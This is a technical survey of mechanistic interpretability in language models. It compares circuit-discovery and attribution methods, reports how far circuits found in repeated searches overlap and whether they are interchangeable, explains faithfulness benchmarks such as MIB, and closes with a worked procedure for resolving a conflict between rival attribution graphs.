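The strictness of the test also affects how much the circuits overlap. Chen, Jin and colleagues tried another search method, one that learns which edges to keep. When it only had to choose correctly between the two names, the lowest overlap between a pair of circuits was 6%. When it had to match the model's probabilities for the entire vocabulary, the lowest overlap was 34%. They attribute the greater stability to edges that the task doesn't need. Another interpretation is that the stricter test eliminates many of the alternative circuits.

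### Whether different circuits are interchangeable

If two circuits perform the same computation, it may not matter that their edges differ. Two studies from 2026 tested this and reached opposite conclusions.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* examines a copying task in which the model should predict D after a sequence of the form A B C D … A B C. A team at the Technical University of Darmstadt ran ACDC on five Pythia models with words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and with a mixed sample. In the largest model, circuits for different bands shared 37% of their edges on average. Circuits from repeated searches on the same band shared only slightly more, at 39%.

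The differences had little effect on the circuits' performance. In the largest model, edges that appeared for only one band raised accuracy on the other bands 97% as much as on their own band. In all models but the smallest, the edges found for at least three of the five samples alone recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. When the team swapped internal states between prompts with rare and common words in these models, the output followed the swapped state at least 94% of the time.

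The Darmstadt researchers checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small transformers on a task in which a cue at the start determined the rule. One cue required the model to copy the answer from the prompt, and the other required it to recall the answer from a memorised table. Circuits for the same cue overlapped by 79%, and circuits for different cues by 21%. Edges specific to one cue gave no benefit under the other. The tests can therefore detect different circuits, so the interchangeable circuits in the copying task are not just a result of tests that always find agreement.

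Mahale (2026) asked in *Explanation Multiplicity* whether two competent analysts would give a regulator the same account of a model. The study combined published options, such as how to ablate and which metric to use, for discovering and evaluating circuits for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. Of the 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a usable circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a statement of its size and the layers that contain most of it.

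In 73% of pairs, the two analyses led to different statements, and the median pair of circuits shared 4% of its edges. The most common statement, from 41% of the analyses, placed the behaviour mainly in the early layers, while the next most common, from 28%, placed it in the late layers. The evaluation metric was the most influential choice, but 59% of pairs still disagreed after it was standardised. Much of the disagreement comes from circuit size. When the circuits were the same size and the statements left size out, 27% of pairs disagreed, compared with 38% for random circuits.

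Mahale also found that the circuits were not interchangeable. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of examples, which is almost exactly the rate their accuracies would produce by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015.

### Why the two studies conflict

The studies kept circuits of very different quality. Except in the smallest model, every circuit in the copying study retained at least 80% of the model's accuracy. About a third of Mahale's circuits had only 10 edges, and accuracy across the circuit sizes ranged from 51% to 95%. Guessing between two names would be right half the time, so a circuit with 51% accuracy hardly performs the task, and two such circuits can't be interchangeable in any useful sense.

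This isn't the whole explanation, because kappa stayed below 0.05 even for the large, accurate circuits. But kappa measures whether circuits make the same mistakes. If two circuits are each right 95% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, they agree on 90.5% of examples. They could still share a mechanism and fail on different examples because each is missing a few edges that the other has.

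The two studies look rather similar if judged by agreement alone. In the four larger Pythia models, pairs of circuits agreed on 78–93% of examples. The circuits' average accuracies were between 88% and 96%, and at those accuracies, unrelated mistakes would produce about 79–92% agreement. The case for interchangeability in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* therefore depends on the tests of shared edges and swapped states. Mahale's study has no equivalent of either test.

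The tasks also differ. Copying a sequence may require only one mechanism, while the circuit for indirect object identification runs from duplicate-token heads in early layers to name-mover heads in late ones. If each statement has to name one group of layers, two statements about the same mechanism could therefore contradict each other.

Both results could be correct for their own tasks and methods. The obvious next experiment would be to test whether the edges shared by most of the accurate circuits in Mahale's collection can do the task.

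The Darmstadt team is also cautious about redundancy. Its results directly support two sources of variation: ACDC is unstable from one search to the next, and different minimal subgraphs can perform the same function. The results are also compatible with real parallel routes in the model, but the team considers that unproven. Showing that the model has such routes would require ablating several circuits.

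### Groups of neurons that can replace each other

A search can be more complete when it covers only one prompt. Researchers at the company Goodfire had changed a large Qwen model's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba" by removing 18 neurons. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) used three smaller models to study how many neurons such a result requires, with questions like "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" To answer this, a model has to identify Simba as the main character and then Scar as his father's killer.

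For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the simpler question about the main character. This made the model prefer the intermediate answer, such as "Simba", in 28 of 32 cases. Replacing 12 random neurons never did. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. On the *Lion King* question, four neurons were enough to change the answer in Qwen3-1.7B. For Qwen, 3 of 10 cases had subsets that shared no neurons but could each change the answer, as did 7 of 10 for Llama and 7 of 8 for Gemma.

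Such subsets were more common when the model was less sure of its answer. They existed in 13 of 15 cases where the right answer's logit led the intermediate answer's by less than 4, but in only 4 of 13 where the lead was larger. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the data, so the pattern needs confirmation.

Simple addition could produce the same pattern without any redundancy. Suppose four neurons can each reduce the lead by 2. If the lead is 3, any two of them can change the answer, so two separate pairs can each change it. If the lead is 5, changing the answer takes three neurons, and any two groups of three overlap. The neurons do the same thing in both cases. Yavuz found that effects within the groups were roughly additive, though the total was usually somewhat less than the sum.

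The experiment shows that a successful intervention on 18 or 12 neurons doesn't identify those neurons as the mechanism. In a related test on questions about capital cities, setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the right answer's lead by 27%, but replacing their activations with those from other questions had almost no effect. The neurons' activations were nearly the same for every question, so they could affect the answer without carrying information about the city.

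### One mechanism at a coarser level

Even if no test could separate two explanations, one of them might still be the true one. Méloux and colleagues compare the situation to classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. Physicists use both. One could likewise judge an explanation of a circuit only by whether it predicts the model's behaviour and helps to control it.

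The comparison supports the view that explanations are indeterminate, but anyone with access to a neural network can read off every weight and every activation in a run. How to summarise these facts may be indeterminate. A common reply to the sceptics is that the summaries disagree because they are too detailed. Many different sets of edges could belong to one mechanism, so summaries that pick out different edges could still describe the same mechanism.

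The copying study gives this reply its best support. The edges that ACDC found under all conditions tended to belong to the heads known to do the copying. Some of these heads attend to the previous token, and others find the earlier occurrence of the sequence and copy what followed it. Most of the edges that varied belonged to heads whose attention was scattered or focused on the first token.

Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, provide a comparison across methods. They studied models that grade texts, and traced circuits for judging whether one sentence follows from another. PEAP estimates the effect of patching each edge from gradients, and LRPEAP does the same with different rules for the backward pass. ACDC tests the edges one at a time. From each method they took the 200 highest-ranked edges and measured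 the overlap of the edges and of the heads and MLPs they connect:

| Methods compared | Edges, Qwen2.5-7B | Heads and MLPs, Qwen2.5-7B | Edges, Gemma-3-12B | Heads and MLPs, Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEAP and LRPEAP | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| PEAP and ACDC | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.31 |
| LRPEAP and ACDC | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.29 |

The methods agree more about components than about edges in every row, but random selections also overlap more on components because a model has far fewer of them. For Qwen, the agreement between ACDC and the other methods is only about one and a half times the level reached by the top 1% of random selections for components, compared with more than ten times for edges. The higher agreement on components is therefore weaker evidence of a common mechanism than it appears. PEAP and LRPEAP also agree partly because they share most of their procedure.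 The comparison used only ten pairs of prompts.

Feldhus and colleagues found a similar gap when they applied PEAP to separate halves of the same data. For grammar judgments in Gemma-3-27B, the circuits from the two halves shared 34% of their edges and 65% of their components. They think the larger model has several equivalent paths through the same components, and each half of the data brings out different ones.

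A description can also be too coarse to explain a prediction. "The model picks the name that occurs once" fits every successful circuit for the Mary-and-John task, including one that only counts names, because it describes the behaviour and leaves out the mechanism. An explanation has to rule out some other way of producing the same answer. "The model looks up the earlier occurrence and copies the next token" rules out a memorised table. The transformers with two cues show that experiments can tell such mechanisms apart, even when the individual edges differ from one search to the next.

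## Can experiments decide which graph is right?

Experiments can check some of the predictions a flow graph implies. If the graph ranks one token above another, removing the first should change the output more than removing the second. If it shows a small set of edges as the route to the answer, the model should still give that answer when only those edges work normally. Researchers also test the methods on models whose circuits they already know. Because these tests check different things, Information Flow Routes can score nearly best on one and worse than chance on another.

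### Removing tokens in order of score

The simplest test needs only one score per input token, so it can compare all three kinds of graph:

1. Run the model on the prompt and record the probability of the predicted token.
2. Blank the token with the highest score, usually by setting its embedding to zero, and record the probability again. Continue down the ranking until no tokens are left.
3. Restore the prompt and blank the tokens in the opposite order, starting with the lowest score.
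4. Measure the area between the two probability curves.

With a good ranking, the probability falls early in the first run and late in the second. Suppose a prompt has three tokens and the probability starts at 0.8. It falls to 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 in the first run and to 0.7, 0.6 and 0.1 in the second. The gaps between the curves are 0, 0.4, 0.5 and 0, so the area between them is 0.3 if the horizontal axis runs from 0 to 1. A random ranking gives an area of about zero.

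In the GPT-2 small test by Chen and colleagues, Information Flow Routes scored 0.084, nearly matching UNPACK's 0.085. AttnLRP scored 0.066 and CP-LRP scored 0.049. The area for Information Flow Routes was positive on 99% of the 300 sentences.

This is a strong result for a method whose scores don't depend on the output token. But each sentence had only one target, the model's top prediction, so the test didn't measure whether a method can separate the support for one word from the support for another. The test also can't detect a wrong route, because two graphs that give the tokens the same scores get the same result even if they connect those tokens to the answer through different steps.

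The choice of sentences and tokens matters too. Chen and colleagues kept only sentences where the model predicted an ordinary word with a probability of at least 10%. Without this filter, two thirds of the targets were line breaks and punctuation, which become more likely as the context disappears. They also never blanked the start-of-text marker, which they regard as an attention sink with no causal effect. This excludes a token on which rollout and contribution routes often disagree, and in the robot-control model the start marker did have a causal effect.

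### How the removal affects the result

Zeroing an embedding is only one way to remove a token. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) compared deletion, which shortens the text, with replacement by tokens from other examples, which keeps its length. They kept the 20% of tokens that a method ranked highest, removed the rest, and counted how often the kept tokens preserved the prediction better than random sets of the same size.

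For Llama 3.2 on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, attention weights beat the random sets 86% of the time under deletion but 43% under replacement. Gradient scores beat them 84% and 83% of the time, so which method ranks higher depends on the type of removal. For Qwen 2.5 on the same task, attention beat the random sets 77% of the time under both. In five of 28 combinations of model and dataset, changing the type of removal moved attention's win rate across 55%, which Basu and Chakraborty treat as the minimum for positive evidence.

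The random sets are an important baseline because removing most of a text usually disturbs the prediction, whichever tokens are removed. Under deletion, 18 of the 56 rankings tested on English text did worse than random selection.

Tests that use the scores themselves instead of their order have another problem. Some keep each token with a probability equal to its score, so a method with higher scores keeps more of the text. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that random scores kept about 80 tokens of a movie review on average, while the gradient-based method DeepLIFT kept 20. The random scores also preserved the prediction better, scoring 0.132 to DeepLIFT's 0.087. Rollout would have the opposite problem if such a test used its scores directly, because they add up to 1 and the test would keep only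 one token on average, however long the prompt.

Huang and Chan correct for this by raising all of a method's scores to a power that gives every method the same average. For example, scores of 0.81 and 0.25 average 0.53. Their square roots, 0.9 and 0.5, average 0.7 and stay in the same order. After the correction, random scores came last of nine methods on this measure, averaged over five datasets.

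The Grad-ELLM paper also reports tests with attention free to change and with attention frozen at its original values. One measure was how much removing high-scoring tokens changes the output. With free attention, the paper's own method, Grad-ELLM, ranked first on Llama 3.1 8B, and Value Zeroing, which measures the effect of zeroing a token's representation, ranked eighth. With frozen attention, Value Zeroing ranked first and Grad-ELLM seventh. This reversal comes from one dataset of yes-or-no questions, BoolQ. Without it, Value Zeroing would have the highest average in both versions. Freezing attention can therefore reverse a ranking, but not reliably.

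### Keeping a circuit and patching the rest

Token removal doesn't test edges. For this, researchers keep a circuit and patch everything else, as Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, did for a range of methods. MIB is a benchmark with fixed tasks, models and contrast prompts. For indirect object identification, the contrast prompts are sentences with three different names. The test has four steps:

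1. The method scores the edges of the model on a set of training prompts.
2. The researchers select a circuit that contains a fraction *k* of all edges.
3. They run the model on a new prompt. The edges in the circuit work as usual, while all the others carry their values from the contrast prompt.
4. They measure the logit difference *m* between the right answer and the wrong one.

The faithfulness of the circuit *C* is

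$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m(N)$ is the logit difference in the full model and $m(\varnothing)$ is the difference with every edge patched. Suppose these are 3 and 1. A circuit with a logit difference of 2.6 then has a faithfulness of 0.8, and one with a difference of 4 has a faithfulness of 1.5. Values above 1 can occur when the circuit leaves out parts of the model that lower the right answer's logit, as two heads in GPT-2 small do.

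Because faithfulness depends on the size of the circuit, Mueller and colleagues compute it at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, and combine the results into two area measures:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk .$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher for circuits that do the task better, even when they outperform the full model. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is best at 0 and rises with any departure from the full model. Suppose one method's circuits have a faithfulness of 1.5 when they include up to half of the edges and 1 when they include more, while another method's circuits have 0.5 and 1 over the same ranges. Both methods have a CMD of 0.25, but their CPRs are 1.25 and 0.75.

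On CMD, Information Flow Routes falls far behind EAP-IG-inputs, one of the leading causal methods. (Mueller and colleagues rounded the scores.)

| Task and model | Random circuits | Information Flow Routes | EAP-IG-inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification, GPT-2 small | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.03 |
| Indirect object identification, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| Indirect object identification, Gemma-2 2B | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.04 |
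| Indirect object identification, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| Multiple-choice questions, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.14 |

A method whose circuits recover nothing with up to half of the edges and everything with all of them would get a CMD of 0.75, because the calculation draws a straight line between those two points. The random circuits score close to this. Such a method would get a CPR of 0.25, but Information Flow Routes gets only 0.09 on Llama-3.1. Its faithfulness must therefore be negative at some circuit sizes, which means that keeping the selected edges was worse than patching everything. It also did worse than random circuits on a separate, hidden test set for this task, with a CMD of 0.89 against 0.75.

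Both measures give most of their weight to large circuits. Circuits with up to 10% of the edges account for only a tenth of the area, and a readable flow graph is usually much smaller than that. A method would get a CMD of about 0.03 if its circuits recovered nothing with up to 3% of the edges and everything with more, so a good score doesn't guarantee that the few edges in a drawing are the right ones.

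### How MIB adapted Information Flow Routes

Information Flow Routes normally traces a single prompt, but each circuit in MIB has to work for many prompts and has whole attention heads and MLPs as its nodes. Mueller and colleagues kept the proximity rule but applied it to the output of one component and the input of another.

The scores of all edges into the same node add up to 1, so they aren't comparable between nodes. An edge that supplies half the input of an unimportant head scores 0.5, while one of twenty equal inputs to a crucial head scores 0.05. Mueller and colleagues therefore started at the logits and repeatedly added the highest-scoring edge into a node already in the circuit, rather than taking the highest-scoring edges in the whole model. This keeps the circuit connected to the output, but an important edge can still be added late if its node has many inputs.

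EAP-IG-inputs has an advantage because it uses the same contrast prompts as the test. The method builds on edge attribution patching (EAP), which scores an edge from *u* to *v* as

$$(a_u - a'_u) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a_v},$$

where $a_u$ and $a'_u$ are the outputs of *u* on the original and contrast prompts, and $a_v$ is the input of *v*. EAP-IG-inputs averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts' embeddings. An edge that carries the same vector on both prompts scores zero, however large the vector is.

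Information Flow Routes gives such an edge a high score if the vector makes up much of the next state. Including the edge doesn't help in the MIB test, because patching would give it the same value anyway, but it still counts towards the circuit's size. The method finds many generic heads on indirect object identification, so this probably explains part of its poor result. MIB did not test the subtracted routes that Ferrando and Voita use to remove generic heads.

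Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, also tried Information Flow Routes on this benchmark and dropped it because it did clearly worse than EAP-IG-inputs. The low scores are good evidence against using the method in this form to find circuits for a contrast, but weaker evidence against its account of what each vector added to the final state on one prompt.

### Models with a known circuit

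Researchers can check a graph directly if they know which edges belong to the circuit. Mueller and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer with four heads per layer to do indirect object identification using a simplified version of the known circuit. They scored each method by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen circuit edge ranks above a randomly chosen edge outside the circuit. A perfect ranking scores 1, and random guessing should score about 0.5.

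| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | CMD on GPT-2 small (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Exact patching of every edge | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Information Flow Routes | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |

Information Flow Routes ties with EAP-IG-inputs on the known-circuit test, although its CMD on GPT-2 small is 14 times as large. The known-circuit test gives equal credit for every true edge, even one that matters little to the answer, whereas CMD only requires that the selected edges together reproduce the logit difference.

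Exact patching gets the best score on GPT-2 small but scores below random on the known circuit. It also does badly on Qwen-2.5, with a CMD of 0.49 against 0.02 for EAP-IG-inputs, which only estimates the effects that exact patching measures. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples, since patching every edge is slow. They also point out that the effects of removing edges one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many at once.

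Researchers can check a graph against the known circuit, which they can't do for language models. But this test covers only one small model, which was trained to have that circuit. A method could recover the circuit well and still fail on a model that developed its own way of doing the task.

MIB evaluates circuits and features separately, so it doesn't test attribution graphs, but one of its feature tests is relevant to the graphs' nodes. The researchers swapped selected features between two prompts and checked whether the answer changed as expected. When Gemma-2 2B answered easy science questions, swapping the features that carry the answer worked 70% of the time with sparse autoencoder features and 82% with ordinary entries of the model's vectors, averaged over layers. This is evidence against assuming that learned features are always better units, but the test did not include transcoders.

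### The ablation, the contrast and the metric

Miller and colleagues showed in 2024 that changing the ablation can reverse the ranking of circuit-finding methods, according to *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026).

MIB shows that the choice of ablation also affects the search for a circuit. On GPT-2 small, basic EAP has a CMD of 0.03 with contrast prompts and 0.29 with averages (lower is better). Mueller and colleagues expected contrast prompts to do better because their test also uses contrast prompts. On the known circuit, averages score slightly higher, 0.78 to 0.73, so contrast prompts don't find more of the true edges there.

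A contrast prompt also changes what the circuit has to explain. Mueller and colleagues note that if the prompt replaces a name with a random one, the circuit only has to explain why the model scores the right name above that random name.

The metric can matter as much as the ablation. On multiple-choice questions with Llama-3.1, a method that scores single vector entries instead of edges has a CPR of 1.87, compared with 1.05 for EAP-IG-inputs, but its CMD is worse, at 0.33 against 0.14. Mondorf and colleagues raised the average CPR on three tasks from 1.59 to 1.83 by averaging the scores of four methods, while the CMD stayed at 0.03. This is an improvement if one wants circuits that do the task well, but not if one wants circuits that match the model.

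Even the exact definition of the target can decide the result. When Chen and colleagues used AttnLRP to explain the raw logit, it passed the token-removal test on only 6% of sentences, but it passed on 99% when they measured the logit relative to the average across the vocabulary.

Seth and colleagues report several checks instead of one score. Their software, CircuitKIT, tests a circuit with both patching and ablation, tries it on new samples, reworded prompts and a related task, and compares it with random circuits of the same size. It gives no faithfulness score when the original and contrast prompts have nearly the same logit difference, because if the two values were 1.00 and 0.98, for example, a change of 0.01 would count as half of the behaviour.

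### States that the model never enters

A more basic objection is that interventions put the model in states that no ordinary text would produce. Values from a contrast prompt are better than zeros or noise because each one occurs on a real input, but they may never occur together with the rest of the model's state. For example, if an experimenter copies the outputs of GPT-2's duplicate-token heads from a sentence that repeats a name into a run on a sentence with three different names, later heads receive the signal that a name has occurred twice, alongside states from a sentence with no repeated name.

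The objection applies especially to small circuits. When a circuit contains 1% of the edges, the other 99% carry values from another prompt. The remaining edges may produce the right answer by a method the full model doesn't use. The three-edge circuit that seemed to count names probably did this. Patching a single edge leaves the rest of the run much closer to normal.

Huang and Chan's results on BoolQ may reflect the same problem in the inputs. They divided the change in output from blanking part of the prompt by the change from blanking all of it. With free attention, this ratio averaged 1.89 even for random scores, so blanking part of the prompt often changed the output more than blanking all of it. The partly blanked prompts may have disrupted the model's processing, or blanking everything may have changed a yes-or-no answer so little that the ratio became large.

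One could fine-tune the model to handle damaged inputs, but Basu and Chakraborty object that the results would describe a different model from the one in use. They prefer to compare different kinds of removal on the original model. If a result holds for every kind and beats random removals of the same size, it is unlikely to come from the damage alone, though it could still come from a flaw shared by every kind of removal.

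### Rival routes

Interventions can also miss a route because another one takes over. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can happen inside a single attention head. If two tokens share nearly all the attention and have the same value, masking either one hardly changes the output, but masking both can change it completely.

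Gradients have the same problem. As in the worked example, the sensitivity to a token's attention score depends on how much the token's value differs from the head's average, so it is close to zero when all the tokens with substantial weights have similar values. Edin and colleagues found such cases in every input they examined, averaging 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset, though the exact counts depend on their cut-offs. In these cases, ablating the two largest attention scores together changed the output by more than the sum of the effects of ablating each one separately.

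The remedy is to flatten the attention weights when computing gradients, for example from 0.88 and 0.12 to 0.73 and 0.27. This brings in tokens with different values, so the gradient no longer vanishes. Together with two other corrections, flattening raised the average CPR on MIB from 1.56 for EAP-IG-inputs to 2.13, while CMD stayed about the same.

Edin and colleagues don't think a joint effect is always the right one to measure. If an edit would change only one attention score, that score's separate effect is the relevant one. In a deep model, it is hard to know which later scores an early edit will change, because the number of possible paths grows exponentially with depth.

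### A procedure for one conflict

No single score can choose between two graphs, but experiments can test the particular claims on which they differ. A reasonable procedure has six steps:

1. Match the target and the units. Recompute both graphs for the same output token, where the methods allow it, and sum the scores to the same tokens or components.
2. Check for known faults. For rollout, look at the value vectors and the pull towards early tokens. For an attribution graph, look at the error nodes and repeat the analysis with another transcoder.
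3. Use a contrast prompt that changes only the disputed information, as the three-name sentences do for indirect object identification.
4. Intervene on the disputed part with attention frozen and again with attention free. Include random interventions of the same size as a control.
5. Remove the rival routes together as well as separately.
6. Report the claims that survive, along with the target, contrast and intervention used for each. If two incompatible routes pass every test, report both, since this may be a case of non-identifiability.

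In the worked example, rollout ranked token A first, contribution routes ranked B first, and the attribution graph ranked C first. Using the same target for both methods settles the conflict between B and C in favour of C. A can't be a source of content because its value vector is zero.

The contrast prompt replaces C with a token D that gets the same attention but has the value vector (4, 0) instead of (0, 4). The logit falls from 0.6 to 0, and since A and B contribute the same vectors as before, the whole difference comes from replacing C. Subtracting ordinary contribution routes would miss this, because D has the same importance as C, 0.167.

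This contrast can't test A's effect on attention because that effect is the same in both prompts. Replacing A with a token whose value vector is also zero but whose exponential is 2 instead of 12 would test it. The exponentials then add up to 10, so C's attention weight doubles to 0.30 and the logit rises to 1.2.

The earlier deletions and maskings agree with this, but each removed only one token. Masking A and B together leaves C with all the attention and raises the logit from 0.6 to 4. This increase of 3.4 is about three times the sum of the separate effects, 0.9 and 0.2. When only one of them is removed, most of its attention goes to the other, so testing one token at a time understates how much A and B together lower the logit.

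Two claims survive: C supplies all of the target's logit, and A and B lower it by drawing attention away from C.
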